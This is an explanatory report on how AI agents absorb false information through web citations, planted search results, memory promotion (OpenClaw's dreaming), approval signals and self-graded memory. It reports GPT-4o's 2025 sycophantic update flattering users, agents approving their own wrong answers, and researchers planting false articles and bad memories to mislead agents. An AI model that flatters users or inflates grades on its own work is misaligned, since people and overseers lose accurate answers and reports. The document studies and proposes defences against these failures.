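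Haus Research asked 310 factual questions about technology companies and checked 1,826 citations attached to sentences with a figure in them. It reported that 34.7% of the citations failed. The failures include both pages that lacked the figure and pages that the checking software couldn't read. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, only 1.3% of the links were dead, but about one in six led to a page behind a paywall or login, which may well have contained the figure. Among the pages that opened, 16.1% didn't contain it. The software also read pages without running their scripts, so it would have counted a price loaded by a script as missing.

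Many answers give several citations for the same claim. When Haus counted a claim as failed only if none of its citations supported it, the failure rate fell to 14.4%. Some of the failed claims were probably still true. For example, Perplexity said that the cheapest paid plan from Vercel, a web-hosting company, costs $20 a month, but the Vercel page it cited names the plan without giving the price. Both audits used the models that Perplexity offers to developers, which may behave differently from its consumer app.

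A bigger reason for caution came from Hacker News, where commenters pointed out that the two groups' websites had the same layout and similar "About" pages, and that the same person had submitted both reports to the forum. One commenter said both web addresses had been registered the day before, and another couldn't find any of the listed leaders on LinkedIn. In a separate thread, several people thought AI had written the Trellner report, and one noticed that Trellner's own site was missing from the popularity list the report used to judge other sites.

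None of these observations has been confirmed, and an unknown group can still do a sound audit. But The AI Downside presented the reports as two independent audits that reached the same conclusion using different approaches. If one person produced both, they count as one source, like the three websites that copied one another's income limit. Haus released its full dataset, so a known person or group could rerun the test. Until then, the figures are best treated as unconfirmed leads.

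### Election answers and partisan news sites

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published an audit through *Politico* on September 25, 2026. Its analysts looked at who was behind a page rather than whether AI wrote it. They asked seven chatbots about the US midterm elections, using prompts related to twelve websites that look like local newspapers but belong to political networks. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one such site. Only one answer identified a site as partisan.

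A group called American Independent Media runs one of the sites, The Alaska Independent, whose web address was registered in May 2026, a few months before a close Senate race. The site's name is easily confused with that of the Juneau Independent, an unrelated local paper that reported on who was behind it. A chatbot that named The Alaska Independent as its source would have been accurate, but voters would still have needed to know who ran the site.

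The rates ranged from 70.8% for ChatGPT to 29.2% for Grok, with Claude at 50%. These percentages fit 24 answers per chatbot, which would mean 17 answers for ChatGPT and seven for Grok. That difference is probably real, but the order of the chatbots in between could easily change in a second test. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more often during the period, which could explain at least part of the difference without any political preference in the models. This suggests that publishing more helps a network appear in more answers.

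The headline rate doesn't apply to election questions in general, because NewsGuard built its prompts around those twelve sites. The audit also counted citations rather than errors, and a partisan site can report a fact correctly. NewsGuard has a commercial interest here, since it sells a browser extension that puts its ratings next to chatbots' sources. CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts* found that chatbots were avoiding some of the obvious errors of earlier models but still gave voters a less complete picture than state and local sources did.

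Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) covered an earlier NewsGuard audit in which models sometimes confused established publications with Russian propaganda sites that imitated them. NewsGuard asked ten companies for comment, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Perplexity, and said none replied.

### Whether agents resist a false top result

These problems matter more because agents are not good at noticing when one page contradicts the rest. For example, a traveller on Hacker News wrote that several chatbots had recommended a square in a small town for its street food, but no square of that name existed. The only trace of it was an old Reddit post whose writer had apparently misspelled the name of a real one.

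Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, tested this weakness under controlled conditions. They used GPT-5 to generate four fictional worlds with 15,476 articles on 77 websites, some reliable and some not. Because the people, companies and events were invented, a model couldn't answer from its training. The researchers also dropped any question that GPT-5 could answer at least twice in four tries without searching, which left 587 questions.

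An agent could search for up to 100 rounds and read any article in full. In half of the runs, Shah and Ozgur placed one false article at the top of the first search results. They wrote it to fit the question and included details such as invented statistics or studies. Everything else stayed the same, so the difference between the two sets of runs measures the article's effect.

| | Correct without the false article | Correct with it |
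|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |
| People | 98% | 93% |

The agents barely changed their behaviour when the false article was present. GPT-5 averaged 6.45 searches and page reads per question without it and 6.61 with it, and the models stayed confident in their wrong answers. More searching wouldn't always have helped. In one run, GPT-5 used its tools 162 times to build a timeline and still put the events in the wrong order.

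The people used the same search tool and didn't know which condition they were in. Only a few people took part, and they answered questions from one of the worlds, so the test is a poor guide to how far people outperform models. It does show that a careful reader could find the truth. Several articles typically supported each true claim, while the false one usually had a single source.

Shah and Ozgur suspect that agents treat the top result as the most trustworthy. That is plausible, but they tested only the top position, so a false article in fifth place might have done nearly as much harm. The false article may also have been easier to use, since it was made to fit the question, while an agent had to piece the answer together from several true articles. Druck and Smith's results support this second explanation, because their self-authored pages had a large effect even though the order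 was shuffled every round. A preference for a model's own writing can't explain the false article's effect, at least on GPT-5, because GPT-5 also generated the true articles.

These models are well behind the best ones in use at the end of 2026, and Shah and Ozgur gave them a plain prompt that didn't tell them to compare sources, so a current AI search engine would probably do better. But the more capable models in this group weren't consistently more resistant to the false article. GPT-5 was a much better researcher than o3 under normal conditions, yet with the false article in place it kept a little over a quarter of its normal score, while o3 kept about a third.

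### Possible defences and the companies' replies

Search engines could filter out AI-generated pages. ChatGPT cited enough of these pages in June 2026 to suggest that OpenAI wasn't filtering them strictly, if at all. Druck and Smith doubt that filtering would work well, because people can disguise AI text and a single missed page could start a collapse in their simulations. A filter would also remove accurate pages that AI helped to write, and it would miss an article by someone who asked ChatGPT for a list of films and rewrote it in their own words.

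Another option is to drop near-duplicates from the search results to make them more varied. This would have removed many of the later articles in the simulations, which were almost identical. It only helps if different pages exist to replace them, and sometimes pages agree because they are right. Shah and Ozgur suggest making agents find a second source and look for contradictions before they answer. Developers can build these steps into the software instead of relying on the model to do them. The second source would still have to be independent of the first. None of these remedies has been properly tested against self-authored pages.

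When Axios asked about the collapse study, OpenAI replied that it was "constantly refining" its search indexing, ranking and model behaviour, and Anthropic said, "We are always improving our methods." In the quoted replies, neither company said whether its systems can recognize their own earlier answers on the web.

A small organization can do part of this itself. The housing office knows the address of its own FAQ page, so it can block the agent from retrieving that page. It can't block a residents' newsletter that reprinted the FAQ unless somebody at the office knows about the reprint.

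## OpenClaw and ChatGPT Pulse: keeping what gets used or liked

Even an agent that never comes across its own answers on the web rereads its own notes, and some process has to decide which notes to keep. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run themselves and message through chat apps, tends to keep the notes that its searches return most often. ChatGPT Pulse, a daily briefing that OpenAI has since retired, chose topics partly by what users liked. Use and approval don't establish accuracy, because an agent can use a false note every day and people sometimes like wrong answers. Both are still sensible to consider, since a note that nobody ever needs is probably not worth keeping.

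### How OpenClaw's dreaming works

OpenClaw writes its observations into a new file each day. A much smaller file, MEMORY.md, holds its long-term memory. At three every morning, by default, a background process called dreaming decides what to copy from the daily files into MEMORY.md. (OpenAI and Anthropic use the same name for separate systems of their own.)

OpenClaw's current documentation, *Dreaming*, describes three phases named after stages of sleep. In the light phase, the software gathers recent notes, conversation transcripts and records of past searches, removes duplicates and sets candidates aside. In the REM phase, it looks for recurring themes. In the deep phase, it scores the candidates, giving a small boost to notes that came up in either earlier phase, and writes the successful ones to MEMORY.md.

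A candidate has to pass three thresholds, which OpenClaw's *Memory*, a reference page for its commands, lists by default as a score of at least 0.75, at least three recalls and at least three distinct queries. A language model then compares the candidates that pass with MEMORY.md and decides whether to add each one, merge it with an existing entry or use it to replace an outdated one. The model makes only these decisions, and ordinary code writes the text. The code rejects any rewrite that would remove more than a quarter of the existing entries, and it saves the old version before writing the new one.

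### A false note and a true correction

The score is a weighted sum of six signals, each between 0 and 1. Suppose a housing office clerk reads an old leaflet and tells the agent that the grant's income limit is $80,000. The agent saves this as a note and retrieves it for dozens of residents. Later, a colleague tells the agent that the limit is now $90,000. The agent saves that too, but has retrieved it only once by the time dreaming runs. The weights below are OpenClaw's, and the signal values are illustrative.

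| Signal | Weight | What it measures | False note | True correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 0.24 | How many signals the note has collected from searches and daily processing | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Relevance | 0.30 | How well the note matched the searches that found it | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Query diversity | 0.15 | How many distinct queries found it | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Recency | 0.15 | How fresh it is, halving every 14 days | 1 | 1 |
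| Consolidation | 0.10 | How strongly it recurs over several days | 0.8 | 0 |
| Conceptual richness | 0.06 | How many topic labels its text and file path contain for their length | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Score** | | | **0.866** | **0.504** |

For the false note, the sum is

$$0.216 + 0.27 + 0.12 + 0.15 + 0.08 + 0.03 = 0.866$$

It passes, and the correction fails all three gates. The correction would still fail with the boosts from the first two phases. *OpenClaw Dreaming Guide 2026*, a third-party guide by cz, puts the maximum boosts at 0.05 and 0.08, which would raise the correction's score to only 0.634.

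None of the six signals measures whether a note is true, and neither does the common score based on recency, importance and relevance. If the two notes swapped figures but kept their histories, the often-used note would give 90,000 dollars and the new one 80,000, but both scores would stay the same.

An earlier version gave much the same result. In April 2026, OpenClaw's *Dreaming (experimental)* listed only four signals, with weights of 0.35 each for frequency and relevance and 0.15 each for query diversity and recency. Under those weights, the false note scores 0.900 and the correction 0.530. Users could choose among three modes with score thresholds from 0.75 to 0.85, and the false note would have passed all three thresholds. The two signals added later narrow the gap between the notes only from 0.370 to 0.362.

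In July 2026, an earlier edition of OpenClaw's *Memory* gave the threshold for the nightly run as 0.8, compared with 0.75 now. If the false note's recency dropped to 0.5, the note would score 0.791, which is enough to pass now but would have failed in July.

If later searches return both notes, the correction will collect recalls too and could pass on another night. By default, it has 30 days to pass before it becomes too old. The danger is that the false note reaches long-term memory first.

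### How being kept leads to more use

According to OpenClaw's *Memory architecture*, notes promoted to MEMORY.md normally load at the start of every session, whereas the agent has to search for anything in the daily files. Promoted entries can also carry trigger phrases. If a user's message closely matches one, the software shows the entry to the model without a search, up to three entries at a time. It never does this for notes in the daily files, however well they match.

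Once the false limit is in MEMORY.md, it will usually be in the model's context before a resident asks anything. The correction is in a daily file, which the agent has little reason to search because it already seems to have the answer.

OpenClaw's ordinary search ranks notes by relevance, recency and importance. It doesn't count past recalls, so retrieving a note today doesn't directly make it more likely to come up tomorrow. Promotion closes the feedback loop, because a note that is recalled often enough can be added permanently to the model's context.

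*ZoneClaw* (2026) tested how much a remembered entry affects this kind of agent by placing in its memory a working convention that the user hadn't asked for. The agent adopted the convention in 14 of 30 tasks, but never when the user gave an instruction that overrode it. A policy in memory against unrequested additions cut the number to four. A clerk who knows the right limit could therefore probably override the false note by stating it, but this doesn't help a clerk who has to ask the agent for the limit. The experiment used a convention rather than a factual claim, and the researchers planted it themselves, so the results show only the effect of a note that is already in memory.

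OpenClaw can replace an outdated entry, but in the nightly run the replacement has to pass the same three gates first. The clerk doesn't have to wait for that, because MEMORY.md is a plain text file that anyone with access can edit, and users can also ask the agent to save something there directly. Once somebody knew the entry was wrong, either method would fix it in a minute.

### The case for the design

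OpenClaw's developers argue that a note should be kept "because it kept being useful, not because it was written confidently". This is a good argument against letting an agent rate its own notes as it writes them. The housing agent in the first example gave its false record nine out of ten after using the figure once, and OpenClaw's gates would have held that record back. But the recall count is a weak measure of usefulness, because it goes up when a search returns a note, whether the answer that follows is right or wrong.

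Requiring varied queries stops one person from promoting a note by asking the same question three times. OpenClaw seems to have tightened this rule. In its July documentation, the rule counted distinct combinations of query and day, while in the current version it counts distinct queries from interactive sessions. But residents will ask different questions that could all bring up the same false note, such as what the limit is, whether 82,000 dollars is too much and whether their mother qualifies.

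OpenClaw also limits how much dreaming can reuse its own output. The process writes a Dream Diary, a short narrative for people to read, and the software bars the diary from promotion. The software also marks text it retrieved from memory so that it won't save the same text again as a new note. In the developers' words, "A fact recalled one hundred times stays one fact." These rules resemble Wikipedia's ban on citing itself. They may miss a reply in which the agent restates the false limit in new words, because text the agent wrote can be eligible for promotion.

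The strongest safeguard is a label on each piece of text that records whether it came from the owner, the agent's own work on the owner's material, an untrusted outside source or the system. The software removes untrusted and system text before scoring, so this text can't be promoted, however often it is recalled. After the agent reads a web page, everything it writes before the user's next message also counts as untrusted.

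This would have kept the installer's figure out of MEMORY.md when the agent first read it on his blog. It would also have kept out the correct figure from the grant programme's page, because the label depends on where the text came from rather than whether it is true. A person can undo the protection by accident. If a clerk believes the agent's answer and types, "Write to her that the limit is 80,000 dollars," the false figure then appears in the owner's own words. OpenClaw's developers also acknowledge that some tools, such as those that read local files, don't mark their output as coming from outside.

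Dreaming was also off by default until recently, so only people who turned it on faced these risks. OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* switched it on by default and added the provenance checks in the same change. The developers consider the new default conservative because outside text can no longer trigger its own promotion. That is a reasonable answer to concerns about deliberate attacks, but it doesn't cover honest mistakes such as the clerk's old leaflet.

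### Has anyone measured the loop?

No published experiment appears to have tracked false notes and their corrections through weeks of OpenClaw's dreaming to see which survive. The developers mention "production audits" of always-on agents in which most automatically saved memories were repeated instructions, routine noise and feedback loops, but they don't name the audits or give figures. OpenClaw's *Provenance* describes the research behind the design as "context, not validation" of OpenClaw's implementation.

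In the nearest test, *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) gave agents, including OpenClaw, a stream of 200 grid puzzles built from 25 tasks, with each task returning several times in a new form. OpenClaw's dreaming ran every hour but never promoted a memory. In the low-effort runs, 10 of its 11 memory searches failed. A note can't collect recalls if searches don't return it, so a broken search could keep out good and bad notes alike. Grid puzzles are also very different from an office where people ask about the same limit every day. The result shows that the loop doesn't start in every setting, but not what happens once notes are promoted.

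Other researchers have accounted for this risk in their designs. *MEMOIR* (2026) describes a memory system that credits records when they seem to have contributed to an answer, and it acknowledges that records already in use get more chances to earn credit. To counter this, the system gives a bonus to records that have rarely come up, much like the random exploration that search engines use.

*MEMOIR* never lowers a record's importance. When the researchers let importance fade or penalized records, the system lost facts that it needed only occasionally, and its success at finding the right records for questions that combine several facts fell by about five percentage points. That is a reason not to delete records just because they haven't been used lately. But if importance never falls, a false record keeps any importance it has already gained.

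*When to Forget* (2026) proposes a score based on success instead of use. In its simplest form, where each task uses one record, the formula is

$$\text{Memory Worth} = \frac{\text{successes when retrieved}}{\text{successes when retrieved} + \text{failures when retrieved}}$$

This comes closer to measuring truth, but a note with the false limit could still score high. The false limit of 80,000 dollars gives the right answer for every household below 80,000 or above 90,000. If the office handles 50 households and only six fall in between, the false note scores 44 out of 50, or 0.88. A correction that the agent has never retrieved starts at 0.5, so it would rank lower. One successful use would raise it to 1.0, but the agent has to try it first. If the office doesn't discover all six mistakes, the false note will score even higher than 0.88.

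### How ChatGPT Pulse chose what to research

OpenAI launched Pulse for Pro subscribers in September 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025), ChatGPT did research each night based on a user's chats, memory and feedback, and delivered the results the next morning. Users received five to ten illustrated cards a day, as reported in Bloomberg's *ChatGPT Feature Offers Users a Personalized Daily Briefing* (2025). They could give a card a thumbs up or down, write a comment, or ask for a topic, such as local events on Friday.

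OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Pulse* lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the signals used to suggest topics, along with memories, direct requests, connected apps and news. Pulse also includes subjects close to a user's existing interests, to balance familiar topics with new ones. The page doesn't describe using the ratings to decide which websites to believe.

Platformer's *ChatGPT develops a Pulse* compared the product to a social media feed. OpenAI seems to have anticipated the comparison. Pulse's cards came in one limited batch a day, disappeared unless the user saved them or asked a follow-up question, and ended with a message that there was nothing more. Users could also view and delete their past feedback. One student who tried Pulse early received train information for a stay in Taiwan that he said he would never have looked for. A system that only repeated what he had already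 liked probably would not have found it.

Pulse no longer exists as a separate product. In June 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire Pulse within 14 days and direct users to scheduled tasks, which run a written request at set times. It explained that people found this kind of help most useful when it was personal, led to action and was easy to steer. In a forum thread, *What has ChatGPT Pulse done to help you?*, a user shared a prompt from OpenAI's staff that recreates the briefing from recent chats, saved memories and recurring interests. Users can read and change that prompt, which is harder to do with a preference inferred from clicks.

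### What thumbs did to ChatGPT in 2025

OpenAI had already had trouble using approval as a score, in a setting with much wider effects. In late April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's default model, but began withdrawing the update within days because the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them too readily, even when they described doubtful plans or angry impulses.

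In a follow-up account that May, OpenAI explained that the update had combined several changes, including an extra training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The results of routine tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

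The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were only one of several changes, so it's unclear how much of the flattery they caused. But the episode shows that a trial measuring approval can fail to detect that a model is too agreeable. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the metrics looked good. Later that year, it scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores to train GPT-5.

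Those thumbs helped train a model for everyone, while a thumbs up in Pulse affected what one person saw the next morning. A bad signal in Pulse would therefore have done less damage but been harder for anyone else to notice.

### Liking a topic and liking the evidence

People know best what interests them, so if a user gives a thumbs down to every card about tennis, an assistant should stop researching tennis. OpenAI mostly tests whether ChatGPT's current memory system remembers facts that users also know well, such as that they are vegetarian or which camera they own. Users can correct those facts on a summary page.

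A user's approval is much weaker evidence about the outside world. Suppose the housing office asks 100 residents to rate the agent's answers, and 60% of those who are told they qualify give a thumbs up, compared with 20% of those who are told they don't. Seventy residents have incomes below the true limit of 90,000 dollars, ten are between 90,000 and 95,000, and twenty are above that. An agent that relies on the programme's page gets 48 thumbs up. An agent that relies on a page with a false limit of 95,000 gets 52, because it tells ten more people that they qualify. Those ten will learn that the answer was wrong when the programme rejects their applications, long after they have rated it.

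A remembered preference can also affect a judgement that should depend on evidence. In one case from *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a test of agents with memory, an agent had a stored note that the user generally preferred a model called Atlas because it was familiar and quick to set up. Asked about a model for summarizing financial reports, the agent acknowledged that a rival, Boreal, had better numbers but still recommended Atlas. The note was accurate about the user, but the agent mistakenly treated a general preference as the goal of this task.

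The line is harder to draw when topics are themselves part of the evidence. A homeowner considering a heat pump might like cards about lower bills and dismiss cards about noise and repairs only because she finds them dull. An assistant that follows those ratings could give her a month of accurate cards that add up to a misleading picture of heat pumps.

An assistant could avoid some of this by asking what a thumbs down means. If the user means "not interested," the assistant should adjust its choice of topics, but if the user means "this is wrong," it should recheck the claim. Pulse users could explain which they meant in a written comment, but not with a thumbs down alone. For the heat-pump buyer, the assistant could also cover the main drawbacks once before she decides, even if she has never liked a card about them.

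## Agents that grade their own past work

An agent usually finishes a task long before anyone can tell it whether the result was right. The housing agent answers a question about a grant in seconds, while the application takes weeks. Many agents therefore grade their own work as soon as they finish and store the grade with the record. A wrong record with a high grade can mislead the agent on every similar task.

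### Repeating the stored answer

The damage a bad record does depends on how closely agents follow their stored records. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* with three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. One wrote code to answer clinicians' questions about hospital records, one predicted the path a car should take, and one identified cyberattacks from the network traffic of connected devices. The agents started with 100 to 180 stored examples and worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks, retrieving one to four past attempts for each task.

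The more a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following. Similar tasks often have similar right answers, so this pattern alone doesn't show that stored mistakes cause new ones. To test for that, the researchers gave the driving agent the same retrieved examples with the correct answers filled in. It did better, and when the agent saved everything, the gap between the two versions grew as the run went on. Mistakes in the store were therefore causing some of the new mistakes.

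The rule for adding records made a large difference to how many tasks the agents got right:

| What the agent adds to its store | Hospital records | Driving | Attack detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Work that an AI grader approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Work that matches the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Saving everything was worse than saving nothing, although the difference in attack detection was tiny. The AI grader nearly doubled the hospital agent's accuracy but left the driving agent performing worse than if it had added no records. The last row is a best case, because the researchers imitated a careful human reviewer by comparing each output with the correct answer. The housing office couldn't do that for every question, since it needs the agent for answers it doesn't already have.

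The results of deleting records depended even more on the grader. One rule removed a record if the tasks that used it had gone badly on average. When those tasks were judged by the correct answers, attack detection rose from 63.3% to 67.7%. When the AI grader judged them, it fell from 60.7% to 53.1%. The grader lacked enough information about the task, and good examples were sometimes deleted. A simpler rule removed records that the agent had rarely retrieved lately. Combined with the strict standard for additions, this rule cut the hospital agent's store from 1,012 records to 302 without hurting the agent's accuracy.

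In the final version of the paper, Xiong and colleagues (2026) describe the results of later tasks as "free quality labels" for the records those tasks used. They also warn that some records look correct but make poor examples. The labels are available only if someone learns how the later tasks turned out.

### When the agent can see that its memory is wrong

Experience-following would be less worrying if agents dropped a stored answer as soon as the current web page contradicted it. Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026) studied this in *The Compliance Trap* by giving each web agent a short memory with advice that was plausible but wrong for its task. The advice mentioned real buttons and links on the site, so an agent could follow it without noticing anything odd.

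On 77 tasks from WebArena, a test for web-browsing agents, five models followed the bad advice on their first step 63–72% of the time. When they did, they completed 17–31% of the tasks, compared with 23–49% of the same tasks without memory. The drop was statistically clear only for the two models that did best without memory.

Chen and colleagues had chosen those 77 tasks partly because memory affected their outcomes, which could exaggerate the harm. They therefore built a second test of 231 longer tasks without selecting them this way. Bad advice lowered four models' success rates on this test by 9.5 to 26.0 percentage points. Advice about a different task on the same site made almost no difference, so the extra text didn't cause the drop.

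In one group of these tasks, the website displayed an explicit correction, but the agent's memory contained an instruction to ignore it. Success fell by 3.6 to 25.0 points. The housing agent could similarly open the programme page, read the $90,000 limit and still answer from its note. In the two models that the researchers examined most closely on WebArena, agents that left their usual path because of bad advice returned to it only 7–15% of the time.

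Chen and colleagues emphasize that bad memories reduced stronger models' success rates more, but those models also started with higher rates. On the longer tasks, Gemini 3 Flash fell from 32.9% to 6.9%, losing about four-fifths of its successes. The weakest model, Qwen3.5-9B, fell from 10.8% to 1.3%, an only slightly larger proportional loss of nearly nine-tenths.

Telling agents to distrust their memory can also make them benefit less from good memories, which raised success by 25 to 31 points on these tasks. A warning to verify the memory before acting reduced one model's loss from bad advice by 17.2 points, but it also reduced the model's gain from good advice by 11.0 points.

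A better policy was to try each task without memory and use the helpful memory only after a failure. On WebArena, Qwen3.5-27B scored 50.6% with this policy and 41.6% when the helpful memory was always present. The policy needs some sign that the first attempt failed, which the housing agent doesn't get.

The researchers wrote the bad memories themselves, with help from an AI model. Their results therefore show what happens once an agent has a bad memory, but not how often agents create one.

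### How a wrong record spreads

Agents seem to create bad memories quite often. Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, had models answer factual questions and then grade their own answers without seeing the correct ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 approved 31% of its wrong answers, GPT-5.4 approved 41% and GPT-5.4-mini approved 54%. The conditions differed, so these figures are a poor guide to which model grades best.

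In a further analysis of 300 records, the agent had approved 144, of which only 15 were correct. It must have approved at least 45% of the wrong answers in that set, so the rate of false approval varies a good deal. The questions were evidently hard. An equally lenient grader would let fewer errors into the store on easier questions, because there would be fewer wrong answers to approve.

Asadolahi and colleagues define inflation as the self-grade minus the grade the record deserves. A wrong answer that deserves 0 and gets 0.8 has an inflation of 0.8. The harm comes from uneven inflation, which moves particular wrong records up the ranking. If every record were inflated by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same.

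Suppose the retrieval software picks records at random but favours high scores, giving a record with score $Q$ a weight of $e^{Q/T}$. The number $T$, called the temperature, controls how strong the preference is, and a lower temperature favours high scores more. The store contains $W$ wrong records and $R$ right ones. With honest grades, the wrong records score 0 and the right ones score 1. If inflation raises the wrong records' scores to $b$, their share of retrievals is multiplied by

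$$A_{\text{ret}} = \frac{e^{b/T}\left(W + Re^{1/T}\right)}{We^{b/T} + Re^{1/T}}$$

Take 10 wrong and 90 right records, an inflation of 0.8 and a temperature of 0.5. A right record has a weight of $e^{2}$, or about 7.39. With honest grades, a wrong record has a weight of 1, so the wrong records' share is

$$\frac{10}{10 + 90 \times 7.39} \approx 1.5\%$$

With inflated grades, each wrong record has a weight of $e^{1.6}$, or about 4.95, and their share becomes

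$$\frac{10 \times 4.95}{10 \times 4.95 + 90 \times 7.39} \approx 6.9\%$$

That is about 4.7 times as much. A bigger multiplier doesn't always mean a worse outcome. At a temperature of 0.25, the wrong records' share grows 23-fold but reaches only 4.8%, because the software also favors right records more strongly. As long as the wrong records score below the right ones, their share can't exceed the 10% they would get from random picks. In this model, inflated grades mainly remove the protection that honest grades would have provided.

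The formula describes only one round of retrieval. If the agent follows a wrong record, it may produce a similar wrong answer, approve that too and save it. The store then holds 11 wrong records, and over many rounds they can come to dominate it.

Some agents retrieve records by similarity alone and ignore the score. Inflation then doesn't change which records come up, but it can still do harm if the agent sees the grade next to the record. Asadolahi and colleagues write this second effect as

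$$A_{\text{tr}} = \frac{\tau(b)}{\tau(0)}$$

where $\tau$ is how heavily the agent relies on a record with a given grade. For example, an agent might follow 20% of the records marked "wrong" and 60% of those marked "correct". Marking a wrong record "correct" would then triple its influence, even though it comes up exactly as often as before. In a system where both retrieval and trust depend on the grade, the two effects multiply. Combined with the 4.7 from the earlier example, the wrong records would have about 14 times the influence.

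### Why a stronger judge can fail

One remedy is to have another model, preferably a better one, grade the work too. According to Asadolahi and colleagues, a second grader is useful only if its scores correlate with the truth and it doesn't tend to make the same errors as the first.

Suppose the software corrects each score by moving it halfway towards the second grader's score. The housing agent's false record has a score of 1 but should have 0. If the second grader is a clerk who phones the programme, the clerk would give it 0 and the corrected score would be 0.5. If the second grader is another model that learned the old limit from the same copied websites, it would give the record 1 and the score wouldn't change. If that model also marked down a record with the true limit, the correction would make the ranking worse.

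The paper puts this into a formula. Let $\sigma_b^2$ be the variance of the inflation, a measure of how unevenly it is spread across records. Let $\beta$ be the extent to which the second grader repeats the first grader's errors, and let $\sigma_n^2$ be the variance of its other errors. When $\beta$ is below 1, the best possible correction removes

$$\frac{(1-\beta)^2\,\sigma_b^4}{(1-\beta)^2\,\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_n^2}$$

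of the original variance. If $\sigma_b^2$ is 1 and $\sigma_n^2$ is 0.25, a second grader that repeats none of the first grader's errors removes 80% of the uneven inflation. One with a $\beta$ of 0.8 removes only 14%, although its other errors are no larger.

Asadolahi and colleagues tried several other graders on the records that Claude Haiku 4.5 had written and graded. The table gives correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. Before any correction, the stored scores correlated at 0.22 with the truth.

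| Second grader | Its scores and the truth | Its errors and the first grader's | Stored scores and the truth, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, asked repeatedly | 0.10 | −0.03 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Average of three GPT-5.4 models | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Checker that looks up evidence | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.81 |

GPT-5.4 was better than its smaller version at telling correct work from incorrect work, but its errors correlated with the first grader's about as strongly as the smaller version's did. Averaging three models didn't help, because the two strongest made many of the same errors. Even when all three agreed, they were right only 21% of the time.

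The third column probably overstates how many misconceptions the models share. A grader can only err by scoring a wrong record too high or a right one too low, so any two careless graders will seem to make related errors. If one answer in ten were right, the errors of two graders who flipped coins independently would have a correlation of about 0.26. The last column is better evidence because it measures the benefit directly, and the checker that looked things up did much better on that measure.

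This checker used outside evidence, while the GPT-5.4 judges relied on their built-in knowledge. A strong model with a search tool might also do well. Asadolahi and colleagues claim only that greater capability wasn't enough on these records, not that models can never judge stored work.

### Self-graded memory still beat no memory

An agent with inflated grades can still do better than one that remembers nothing. Asadolahi and colleagues showed this on BIRD, a test of 1,534 questions that an agent answers by writing database queries. They compared three versions of the agent, all using the same model. The first had no memory, the second stored and graded every attempt, and the third also lowered the grades of suspicious records.

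The software flagged a record as suspicious if its query crashed, ran too long or gave different results when repeated. It also flagged a record if its query returned nothing when the question should have had an answer, or if the query searched for a name missing from the question, which suggested that the agent had copied the name from an old record. This check missed many wrong records, but about 90% of those it flagged were wrong. If demoting a good record does as much harm as demoting a bad one does good, demoting flagged records helps overall as long as more than half of them are wrong.

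| Version | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No memory | 52.4% |
| Self-graded memory | 54.0% |
| Self-graded memory with corrected grades | 56.9% |

The agent approved 76% of its own wrong queries, yet using its memory still raised its score by 1.6 points, or about 25 more correct answers. A lenient grader is therefore a reason to correct the grades rather than abandon memory. Correcting them added another 2.9 points. Because the correction changed only the grades and not the text of the records, the gain is good evidence that inflated grades were lowering the score.

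The size of the gain is less certain. Asadolahi and colleagues ran the test with the questions in two orders, and the correction added 1.9 points in one run and 3.9 in the other. The smaller gain is barely distinguishable from chance.

Memory also strongly influenced the agent's answers in these runs. The agent got 32% of questions wrong when it retrieved no wrong answers that it had previously approved, and 61% when every record it retrieved was one. The error rate rose for easy, moderate and hard questions alike, so question difficulty alone doesn't explain the increase.

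Many bad database queries fail visibly, as Voyager's faulty routines do, but a wrong income limit doesn't. For research agents, the paper suggests checking that a citation works and supports the claim, and that several sources agree. The housing agent's false record would pass both checks, because the installer's blog gives that figure and other websites have copied it.

### Separating the worker from the reviewer

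Another approach is to collect more evidence before the agent saves anything. In *Beyond Self-Reflection*, Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026) propose a design called Execute-Distill-Verify. Two different models each attempt a task twice without seeing each other's work. A third model compares the four attempts and proposes lessons. The first two models then review each lesson separately, with access to the task's rules and tool responses. The system saves only the lessons that both approve. None of the models is given the correct answer.

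The design targets lessons that repeat the mistake they came from. In the paper's example, the rules forbid customers to pay for a reservation change with a travel certificate. An agent tries this anyway and is refused. It then notes that next time it should do the steps in a different order and try again, a lesson that still recommends the forbidden payment.

Human reviewers checked lessons from retail customer-service tasks for this problem, without knowing which design had produced each lesson. They found it in 22% of the lessons that a single agent drew from a single attempt, 11% of those that one model drew by comparing four of its own attempts, and 5% of those from the new design.

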